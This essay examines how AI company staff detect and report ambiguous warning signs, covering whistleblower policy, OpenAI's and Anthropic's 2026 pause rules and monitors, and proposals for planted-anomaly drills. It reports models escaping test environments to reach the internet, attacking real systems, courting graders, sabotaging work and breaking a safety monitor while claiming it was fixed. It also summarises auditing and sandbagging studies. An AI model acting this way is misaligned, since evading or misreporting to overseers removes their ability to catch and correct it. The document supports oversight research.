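Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. The company said its investigation had confirmed that they handled sensitive information outside its procedures and broke the trust its work depends on. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI defended its decision after the three accused it of putting corporate interests before safety.

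The researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They write that they acted within the company's norms at the time and were not the source of a leak to the press. One had been the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, while internal policies were changing. Another says that she accidentally opened an executive's email through access she had already asked IT to remove, and that she told the executive within minutes.

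Outsiders cannot tell which account is right because OpenAI has not published its evidence. Joshua Achiam, who had left OpenAI in July, agreed that safety researchers should not be free to disclose whatever technical secrets they like. But he argued that the public needed to know what kind of information was involved to judge whether dismissal was justified.

OpenAI did not dismiss them for reporting a warning sign to a manager, on either account. The dismissals may still discourage other employees from reporting, because those employees have to guess what is forbidden. Korbak and colleagues, who have an obvious interest in saying so, report that former coworkers had become afraid to work in ways that were normal a month earlier. The mechanism is plausible. If the rule is "do not send model transcripts to outsiders without written approval", an engineer can follow it and still speak freely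 inside the company. But an engineer who knows only that three respected colleagues lost their jobs over information may become more careful about sharing any information, including a log that the security team ought to see.

According to the letter, people at OpenAI could raise safety concerns and disagree openly until the dismissals. This is compatible with the account of the ignored e-mails, since a company can let people speak freely and still do little about what they say.

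### What staff believe about their managers

The belief that nothing will change has been growing for years among at least some OpenAI staff who worried about security. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, draws on five people familiar with the company's practices. Staff had taken concerns to top leaders and the board since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Some came away convinced that managers cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

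OpenAI answered that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show the programme working. One of Reuters' sources offered some evidence of a change, saying that in August a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work. But the move came after the Hugging Face intrusion, so employees could reasonably conclude that a public disaster had prompted the change after years of internal complaints had failed to. Rakova's interviewees had described the same pattern five years earlier.

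The concern extends to Anthropic. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. Employees said they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several felt executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it may slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

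Samuel Marks, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, describes managers differently. Writing in a personal capacity, he said that concern rises with seniority, Nolan reports. He thinks companies carry on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Both accounts can be accurate. An executive may worry about human extinction and still dismiss a particular complaint about test monitoring, because addressing it would delay a release and because complaints of some kind come in almost every week.

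Mills' sources described arguments inside the companies over whether to release new models or even train them. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking for ways to slow automated AI development. But employees can debate catastrophic risks openly and still not report a strange file. Signing a letter with hundreds of colleagues is much safer than being the only person to say that a particular training run looks wrong, and arguing about superintelligence in general doesn't involve accusing a colleague of a mistake.

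Promises about what will happen after a report also matter. In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic AI risk, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger levels. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the panel included several prominent critics of the industry. With a fixed commitment, an engineer knows in advance which findings would stop the work. Without one, the engineer has to persuade someone to stop it, and that person's likely answer depends on the release schedule. Still, both companies paused some training in 2026 after their models' break-ins, so reports of serious danger can lead to action even without such a promise.

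There are still no good figures on how many AI employees keep concerns to themselves. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which campaigns for stronger protections for employees, is running an anonymous survey of staff at six leading companies and plans to publish a report. The questions cover what concerns people could raise, what stops them, how their companies evaluate concerns and which channels exist. The answers would be valuable, but respondents may be unusually worried or unusually willing to take a risk. The most useful number would be the share of people who saw something odd and said nothing, broken down by reason, because people who are afraid to report need different remedies from people who think reporting is futile.

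### When each team sees only a part

Several teams can each hold a piece of evidence that is too weak to report. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model is dangerous. Three teams each notice a different oddity, and each oddity is three times as likely if the model is dangerous as if it is not. Each team should put the danger at about 3% based on its own evidence. Someone who knew about all three oddities should put it at about 21%, provided that the oddities are independent. If engineers report only dangers they put above 10%, nobody makes a report, even though the combined evidence puts the danger at about twice that threshold.

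The OpenAI teams that separately saw the message board in May and June 2026 were in a similar position, and their members were not necessarily afraid or careless.

The way companies divide up AI work makes the problem worse. In interviews with 27 AI practitioners, also published in 2023, Widder and Nafus found that people often thought responsibility for harm belonged to an earlier or later stage of the work. An engineer who builds a test environment may think the training team is responsible for the model's behaviour, while the training team assumes that whoever built the environment checked whether it was connected to the internet. Anthropic and its contractor Irregular both made a similar assumption before Claude broke into real systems.

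Unclear ownership also makes reporting harder. An engineer who does not know which team is responsible for a concern may have to send it to several teams, each of which can correctly reply that it belongs to another. Training can help by teaching people where to send a concern, but only if a named team has agreed to accept concerns that do not fit anyone's job.

### What company policies and laws protect

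Most whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind objected in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that many of the risks they worried about were not yet illegal. The problem is worse for an engineer who has only a suspicion and may not know whether there is a risk at all.

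OpenAI (2026) published its revised Raising Concerns Policy in January. According to the company's summary, employees may raise issues about AI safety, the law or company policies, and the policy forbids retaliation against them. Employees who would rather not go to a manager or the legal department can use an anonymous line, which has been open at all hours since April 2024. They may also report to government agencies. They still may not reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects.

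An engineer with only a suspicion can use this policy, since "AI safety" is broad enough to include a strange log. But the summary explains what happens next only for possible violations of law or policy, which go to teams such as compliance, legal and security. An agent that writes an unrequested file has not obviously violated anything, and a compliance lawyer is unlikely to know what the file means. Anonymity is also less useful when only one engineer has read a transcript, because everyone will know who reported it.

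In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main set of safety commitments, Anthropic let staff anonymously report possible breaches to a designated officer and promised not to use non-disparagement terms to stop people from raising safety concerns. Here too, the reporting channel was for breaches, so it left out engineers who had seen something odd but could not name a rule that anyone had broken.

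California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is the first American state law written for this situation. It forbids developers of the most advanced models to retaliate against certain employees who report a danger to the authorities or to someone inside the company who can investigate it. The protection has two important limits:

- It covers employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who builds training software may fall outside it.
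- The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

Few ambiguous signs would meet that standard when someone first sees them. SB 53 does more to address the worry that reporting is futile. Large developers must provide an anonymous channel for these employees, update the person who made a report monthly on the investigation, and inform senior officers and directors every quarter. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the channel, which is a lower standard than reasonable cause, but the belief must still be about a catastrophic danger or a breach.

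OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its safety chapter lists signs of a healthy risk culture, including staff who feel comfortable raising concerns, reporting channels that people use, and no retaliation against anyone who has reasonable grounds to believe the information they give the authorities about serious risks. These are examples of good practice that an engineer would find hard to enforce in court.

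The EU's whistleblower directive is binding and covers breaches of the AI Act. It explicitly protects people who report reasonable suspicions as well as proven facts. But the suspicion must be about a breach of the law, and it is less clear how much the directive helps an engineer employed in San Francisco.

U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill as introduced would protect staff who tell a regulator or their own supervisor about what they reasonably believe is a violation of federal law or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger. Unlike SB 53, it would also cover employees without safety duties.

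| Measure | What it covers | An engineer with only a suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy | Issues about AI safety, the law or company policy | Can report it, but the summary describes follow-up only for possible violations |
| SB 53 in California | Catastrophic dangers and breaches of the act, for employees with safety duties | Usually unprotected until there is more evidence |
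| EU code of practice | Serious risks, if there are reasonable grounds for the report | Perhaps covered, but the code is voluntary |
| EU whistleblower directive | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | Covered if the suspicion is reasonable and concerns a breach |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, as introduced | Violations of federal law and failures to respond to specific dangers | Covered only if the engineer reasonably believes that there is such a danger |

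Legal protection also comes late. A law may let a dismissed engineer sue and win compensation two years later, but it does nothing for an engineer whose manager stops inviting them to meetings. Legal protection is most useful to someone who has already reported a serious danger internally and found that nobody will act.

### The case for limits on reporting

AI companies have good reasons to control information. In October 2026, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. A court filing also alleges that he used an internal AI tool to look up executives' dealings with Saudi Arabia. AsiaOne reports that staff with access to OpenAI's code could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work, though the company replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work separate. An employee who can send any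 document to any outsider in the name of safety is a security risk, even if they mean well.

This argument supports limits on what people disclose outside the company, but it is a much weaker reason to limit internal reports. Tighter access does create a conflict, though, because fewer people can notice a problem. If only the four members of a project can read its logs, a spy will find it harder to steal them, but an engineer from another team will never come across a message board. A company can reduce this loss by giving its safety team access to projects that are closed to everyone else.

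The other argument is that encouraging weak reports would overload the people who read them. If 2,000 engineers each sent one doubtful report a month and each report took 15 minutes to check, the checks would take 500 hours a month, or about three full-time jobs. That would use more than half the time of a five-person safety team, but a company that spends billions of dollars on computing could hire three more people, so overload of this size is a staffing choice. The objection is stronger if each check takes a day, or if most reports would stop an expensive training run while someone investigates.

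Stubben and Welch (2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies whose employees made more use of internal reporting systems went on to have fewer government fines and lawsuits, and paid less in them. Well-run companies may simply have both more reports and fewer scandals, and the reports were mostly about misconduct such as harassment or fraud. But the result doesn't support the idea that a high number of reports is a bad sign.

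### Training when the incentives point the other way

In a 1973 experiment, the psychologists Darley and Batson asked 40 theology students to walk to another building and give a short talk. On the way, each passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing. He might have been ill, drunk or resting. Some students had been told they had plenty of time, and others that they were late. Of those in the least hurry, 63% offered some help, compared with 10% of those in the greatest hurry.

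About half the students were on their way to give a talk on the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller stops to help an injured stranger. Preparing the talk was much like a fresh lesson on noticing someone in trouble. Of these students, 53% helped, compared with 29% of the rest. With only 40 people, chance could easily produce that gap, and Darley and Batson concluded that the topic had made no significant difference. The topic may have made students somewhat more likely to help, but being in a hurry had a larger effect.

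The model of the reporting decision leads to a similar conclusion. Suppose a course teaches engineers whom to contact and what to write, which saves 2.5 hours per report. In the workplace where reporting is safe and managers often act, C falls from 5 to 2.5, so the engineer reports anything with at least a 0.5% chance of being dangerous, down from 1%. Where reporting is risky and usually pointless, C falls only from 50 to 47.5. The engineer there must still be 95% sure of the danger, down from 100%, so the course makes almost no difference to whether ambiguous signs are reported.

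Training engineers to notice and interpret warning signs may remain more useful. An engineer who learns a quick way to tell a harmless file from a stolen password can turn a 5% suspicion into near certainty, which is enough to report even in a bad workplace. This is a good reason to teach engineers how to test an explanation. But frightened engineers will report late because they will gather proof on their own first, and an agent may do a great deal of harm in the meantime.

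Safety training can also backfire if the company does not act on the reports it prompts. Engineers who report something and hear nothing back will probably tell their colleagues that reporting is pointless. It would be safer to prepare the people who receive reports, including the executives who set release dates, before training engineers.

The drug-reporting trials in Portugal show that teaching can work very well when people have little to fear from reporting. An AI company could measure how much of that effect remains under deadline pressure by training a randomly chosen half of its teams. It could then compare the share of oddities in their transcripts that trained and untrained teams report, both in ordinary weeks and in the two weeks before a release. If the trained teams report a larger share in ordinary weeks but not before a release, the company should change how it handles release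 dates before paying for another course.

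## Fixed rules, drills and planted anomalies

An engineer who finds an odd log the day before a release has to decide whether to delay the release. A company can avoid this by setting rules beforehand about which signs require engineers to stop work. OpenAI and Anthropic both adopted such rules in 2026, after their models broke into other organisations' systems.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes the new procedure. Automated monitors examine what a model does and, where they can, its written reasoning. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning. The safety, security and research teams are paged when a critical security boundary has likely been breached. If they cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI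 expects them to pause the activity.

The new rule reverses the burden of proof. On 27 June the hacking test continued because on-call staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, the same uncertainty would be a reason to pause. This suits ambiguous warning signs, since nobody can show at first that they are harmless.

However, the pause still depends on people. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes it as automatic, but OpenAI writes that the teams are "expected to pause". OpenAI also wrote in its technical report that it was still building a way to end tests if nobody answered the page.

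The arrangements were tested on 20 September, when an agent found a gap in a training environment's network filter and began sending questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the first question got through, and that someone at OpenAI had acknowledged it within another three minutes. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and staff shut it down manually two and a half hours after the alert. If this was a top-priority alert, they were about two hours late under the August rule.

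Eight days later OpenAI published guidelines for future training runs, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, one guideline is that a run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. That would help if the person on call were asleep, but it would not have stopped the September run, because somebody acknowledged that alert within three minutes. Acknowledging an alert takes one click, so the timer should keep running until someone has made a decision.

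In November, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a faster switch, which can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job. It covers every research job in which a model produces output, and it also stops the models if the switch itself fails. A quick switch is useful, since responders on 19 July took five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests, but the 35 seconds start only once someone decides to stop a job. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes one stop that needs no such decision, because it happens automatically when monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet.

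The November measures also extended the monitoring to all internal uses in which a model has tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

### Who decides, and who has to object

OpenAI also plans to centralise incident response, according to its technical report. The plan covers signs that employees notice as well as those from automated monitors. It lists behaviours that staff must escalate, such as attempts to get round a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents, and sets a response for each level of severity. It also defines who may pause a run, isolate a system or approve a restart. If the list had been in force in May, the team that saw the message board would not have needed to work out what it meant before reporting it.

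The September guidelines cover incentives in more detail. As 卜 describes them, a team that wants to train a model must first write a structured argument that the run is safe. Someone from another team then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, which the training team must answer. Each senior leader who reviews the case has a veto. OpenAI also plans to make safety part of performance reviews.

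The dissenting report is a clever idea because objecting is the dissenter's assigned job, which leaves less reason to fear looking like a troublemaker. But the dissenter reviews an argument written before the run starts or continues, and so may not see a strange file that turns up three weeks later. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them, so nobody yet knows whether a leader will use a veto when a launch depends on the run.

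### Anthropic's automatic block

Anthropic automated more of the decision to stop a test. In its hacking tests, a classifier now looks for attempts to probe or escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an action, it blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a human. The engineer who gets the alert can investigate without having to decide quickly whether to stop the test.

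Anthropic also asks outside testers to check that the environment is sealed before every test, and to have the model try to break out under close supervision before the real runs begin. Checks like these amount to a drill for the environment, and could have shown Anthropic and its contractor the open internet connection behind the earlier incidents.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit on AI standards, told Nolan that the companies' temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but that serious preventative controls "still seem to be missing". He said this in early September, before OpenAI's later measures.

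### Did either company announce training for its staff?

OpenAI's post of 18 August and Anthropic's account of 31 August describe monitors, isolation and pauses in detail, but neither announces a course or drill for staff. The incident-response plan in OpenAI's technical report doesn't either. OpenAI plans automated "probers" that regularly test whether its controls work, but these test the software rather than the people who answer its alerts.

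The beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its main policy on severe risks, already put one team in charge of managing "safety drills". Either company may run exercises without publicising them. If OpenAI does not, the September delay is a good reason to start. A rehearsal in which the automatic stop failed would have shown whether the person on call knew how to end a run by hand.

### When people overrule the rule

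Airlines have a comparable rule that pilots should abandon the landing and go around if the aircraft's speed or position is outside set limits at a certain height on the approach. Yet the Flight Safety Foundation, which studies aviation accidents, reported in 2017 that pilots did so in only about 3% of such approaches. Most of the other landings presumably ended well, which would have made the limits look stricter than necessary.

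Anthropic found something similar in its own reviews. Monitors flag training environments in which a model could earn rewards by cheating, and a reviewer then decides whether each flag is correct. Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in use for longer. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

OpenAI's 30-minute rule has the same weakness, because staff can avoid the pause by deciding that the alert is false. The word "conclusively" in the rule sets a high standard, but a tired responder who has seen 40 false alerts this month may feel sure after five minutes. Requiring a second person from another team to agree would make the pause harder to avoid. OpenAI could also check a random sample of dismissed alerts each month and tell responders which ones they were wrong to dismiss.

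### Signs that nobody foresaw

A fixed rule can cover only the warning signs its writers thought to include. OpenAI could list coordination between agents as a trigger in August because agents had coordinated in May. A rule written a year earlier would probably have mentioned malicious code and stolen passwords, but might easily have left out polite notes asking for a missing file.

Anthropic's account includes a case where an unforeseen sign led to action. In February 2026 the company noticed that a model in training was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. The notes could have been a harmless habit picked up from other tasks, but Anthropic took them as a sign that the model was learning to please its graders. It discarded three days of training and changed the tasks. Anthropic doesn't say whether a person or a monitor saw the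 notes first. A rule about network access or stolen passwords would not have covered them, so somebody had to decide that they justified discarding the training.

A broader rule, such as "pause for anything unusual", would cover such cases, but someone would still have to decide what is unusual, which is the kind of judgement the rule was meant to remove. Companies therefore need rules for known signs and people who can recognise new ones, and they need a way to check whether their people can do this.

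### Fake threats in real luggage

Airports train screeners and measure their performance with software called threat image projection, which inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener spots the threat and presses a button, they see a message that it was fake. They also see a message if they miss it and let the bag through. If the screener stops a bag and no message appears, colleagues search it as usual.

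Planted anomalies could do the same for engineers. A planted anomaly is a warning sign deliberately put into real work, such as an invented transcript line in which an agent saves a password. The person who planted it knows the right answer, which solves the main problem with measuring how people read odd transcripts. Engineers also find out promptly when they miss one, which hardly ever happens otherwise.

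Schwaninger, Hofer and Wetter reported in 2007 that airport screeners who trained regularly with an adaptive computer program became better at detecting projected fake threat images on the job. The study used the program to train screeners and the projected images to measure their detection. There is much less public evidence on whether the images alone make screeners better at finding real weapons, partly because governments keep detection rates secret.

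In 2015, American news media reported that undercover testers had got banned items past airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, although American airports had been using threat image projection for years. The tests covered the whole checkpoint, including body searches, so they don't measure the X-ray screeners alone, but they show that a checkpoint can use fake images every day and still perform badly.

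The method has other weaknesses. A projected gun may look slightly pasted in, and screeners who see the same pictures repeatedly may memorize them. Screeners may also improve mainly at finding whatever appears most often, as in the laboratory study by Becker and colleagues, so an AI company would need to vary the anomalies it plants.

Individual scores are also noisy. A screener who catches 40 of 50 fake threats scores 80%, but their true detection rate could be anywhere from about 67% to 89%. An engineer might see only 12 planted anomalies in a year, and if they caught six, their true rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 75%. A manager can use scores like these to describe a department but should not use them to judge one person.

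### Searching for a flaw planted in a model

AI researchers already plant flaws in models to see whether specialists can find them. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it believed the automated graders used in training would reward, even when users would not want it. They gave it documents describing invented quirks of the graders, such as scoring recipes higher if they included chocolate. Four teams then had up to three days to find out what was wrong with the model.

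Three of the four teams succeeded. They could examine the model's internal workings and its training data, and one useful method was searching the data for documents about graders. The fourth team could only talk to the model, and failed. With only one team in that position, it is unclear whether the failure was due to limited access, skill or luck, though limited access is a plausible explanation. The result also suggests that a course in reading transcripts may achieve little if engineers cannot look at anything else.

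Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, used five models. They had trained three to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and the other two were controls. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts of the models at work, and a researcher with a similar role in Anthropic's real audits had two hours in total to judge the five models. He classified all of them correctly, which would happen by chance one time in 32 if he had tossed a coin for each model.

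The agent working alone reported only one of the three saboteurs. It had spotted almost every case of sabotage by the other two in individual transcripts, but the evidence was lost when it summarised thousands of transcripts in one report. The researcher found that evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for worrying behaviour. Engineers' reports could be lost in much the same way if a safety team passes only a monthly average to its managers.

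Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to hide, which made them easier to catch. In one transcript, a model asked to repair a safety monitor made it return empty results, then said the monitor was fixed. Searchers do worse when flaws are concealed. For *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a team led by the UK AI Security Institute prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed in certain conditions. The team looking for the underperforming models could not reliably tell them from the honest ones.

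All these searchers knew they were in an exercise and had hours or days set aside for it. In the saboteur study, three in five models were saboteurs, whereas an engineer at work may read a thousand harmless transcripts for each dangerous one. No one had to interrupt a colleague, delay a launch or find out which team to tell. These exercises are good tests of interpreting, and of noticing by people who are looking hard, but they don't test reporting or escalation.

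### A trial that a company could run

A company could test all four steps by planting anomalies in engineers' ordinary work. It would randomly assign whole teams to a course, to drills or to neither, because teammates would share what they learned. The course might be an hour on how models misbehave and whom to tell. In the drills, engineers would work through ambiguous transcripts, send real reports and get answers.

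For the next six months, a few people outside those teams would plant anomalies in the transcripts and training logs that engineers in all three groups read anyway. Some would be harmless, such as an ugly but ordinary temporary file. Some of the dangerous ones should be of a kind that neither the course nor the drills covered, to test whether engineers had learned more than a list of examples. Others should come late in the six months, because the gains in the drug-reporting trials often faded after four months.

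| Outcome | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Noticing | Whether the engineer opened the record, and whether they mention the oddity when someone later asks a general question about their week |
| Correct reading | What the engineer thought it was, in the report or in a short interview before anyone reveals the answer |
| Reporting | Whether the engineer told anyone else, including a colleague at the next desk |
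| Time to escalation | Hours from opening the record until someone with authority to stop the work hears about it |
| False alarms | The share of harmless oddities that engineers report as possible dangers |

Suppose untrained engineers report 20% of the dangerous anomalies and the company wants to be able to detect a rise to 35%. If each engineer gets one such anomaly, the number needed in each group is roughly

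n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is 0.20 and p₂ is 0.35. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% limit on finding a difference by chance when there is none, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% probability of detecting the rise if it is real. The answer is about 135 engineers.

That figure assumes that engineers act independently, but members of a team share a manager and habits. With teams of eight and a correlation of 0.1 within each team, the number grows by a factor of 1 + (8 − 1) × 0.1, or 1.7. The trial then needs about 230 engineers, or 29 teams, in each group, for a total of 87 teams and nearly 700 engineers.

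Only the largest AI companies could manage this alone. Planting four dangerous anomalies per engineer instead of one would reduce the number of teams needed by only about a third, to 20 per group, assuming a correlation of 0.3 between the same person's responses. The reduction isn't larger because the extra anomalies mostly give the company information it already has about the same people.

Detecting a difference between the effects of the drills and the course would be much harder. If the course raised reporting to 27% and the drills raised it to 35%, a trial with one anomaly per engineer would need nearly 900 engineers in each of those two groups. A company that can run only two groups should probably compare drills with no training, since the existing evidence gives less reason to expect a large effect from a course.

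We need the harmless oddities to interpret the result. Suppose untrained engineers report 20% of dangerous anomalies and 5% of harmless ones. If training raises those rates to 35% and about 12%, the engineers have only lowered their threshold for reporting, and their sensitivity, or ability to tell the two apart, has not changed. If reports of dangerous anomalies rise to 35% while reports of harmless ones stay at 5%, their sensitivity has improved.

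### Trust, and real incidents mistaken for tests

Tests that trick people can make them angry. In December 2020 the web company GoDaddy sent staff a phishing test that promised a $650 holiday bonus, and then apologised. In 2024 the University of California, Santa Cruz, apologised for a test e-mail about an invented case of Ebola on campus. Engineers who feel that their employer is trying to catch them out may become less willing to report anything, which is the behaviour the test was supposed to measure.

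A company can reduce this risk by telling everyone beforehand that planted anomalies will appear, though not when, and by publishing results only for large groups. It should keep individual scores out of performance reviews, or engineers will neglect their work to look for planted anomalies. The announcement will probably make every group more alert than usual, which would make reporting rates in the trial higher than normal and might shrink the difference between the groups.

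The more serious danger is that people will mistake a real incident for a drill. If a team sees 12 planted anomalies and one real warning sign a year, an engineer who assumes that every anomaly is a test will be right 12 times out of 13. Anthropic's models made this kind of mistake when they attacked real systems that they took to be part of an exercise, and people can make it too. The mistake does little harm if the engineer reports the anomaly anyway, unless the person who receives the report also assumes it is a drill and delays investigating it.

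Airport screeners avoid most of this problem because the message appears within seconds. An AI company could respond nearly as fast by giving a list of planted anomalies to two people, at least one of whom can always be reached. Whoever receives a report would treat it as real until one of the two said the anomaly was planted, which should take about a minute. The two would need to answer well within OpenAI's 30-minute limit, or a fake line could pause a real training run. They should also stop planting anomalies as soon as a real incident begins.

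The fake gun used to test airport screeners appears only on the screen, not in the bag. Planted lines should likewise appear only in the copy that an engineer reads, not in the stored record. OpenAI's September guidelines call for transcripts that nobody can alter, so that investigators can later reconstruct what a model did. A forgotten planted line in those records could lead investigators to look for a fault that the model never had.
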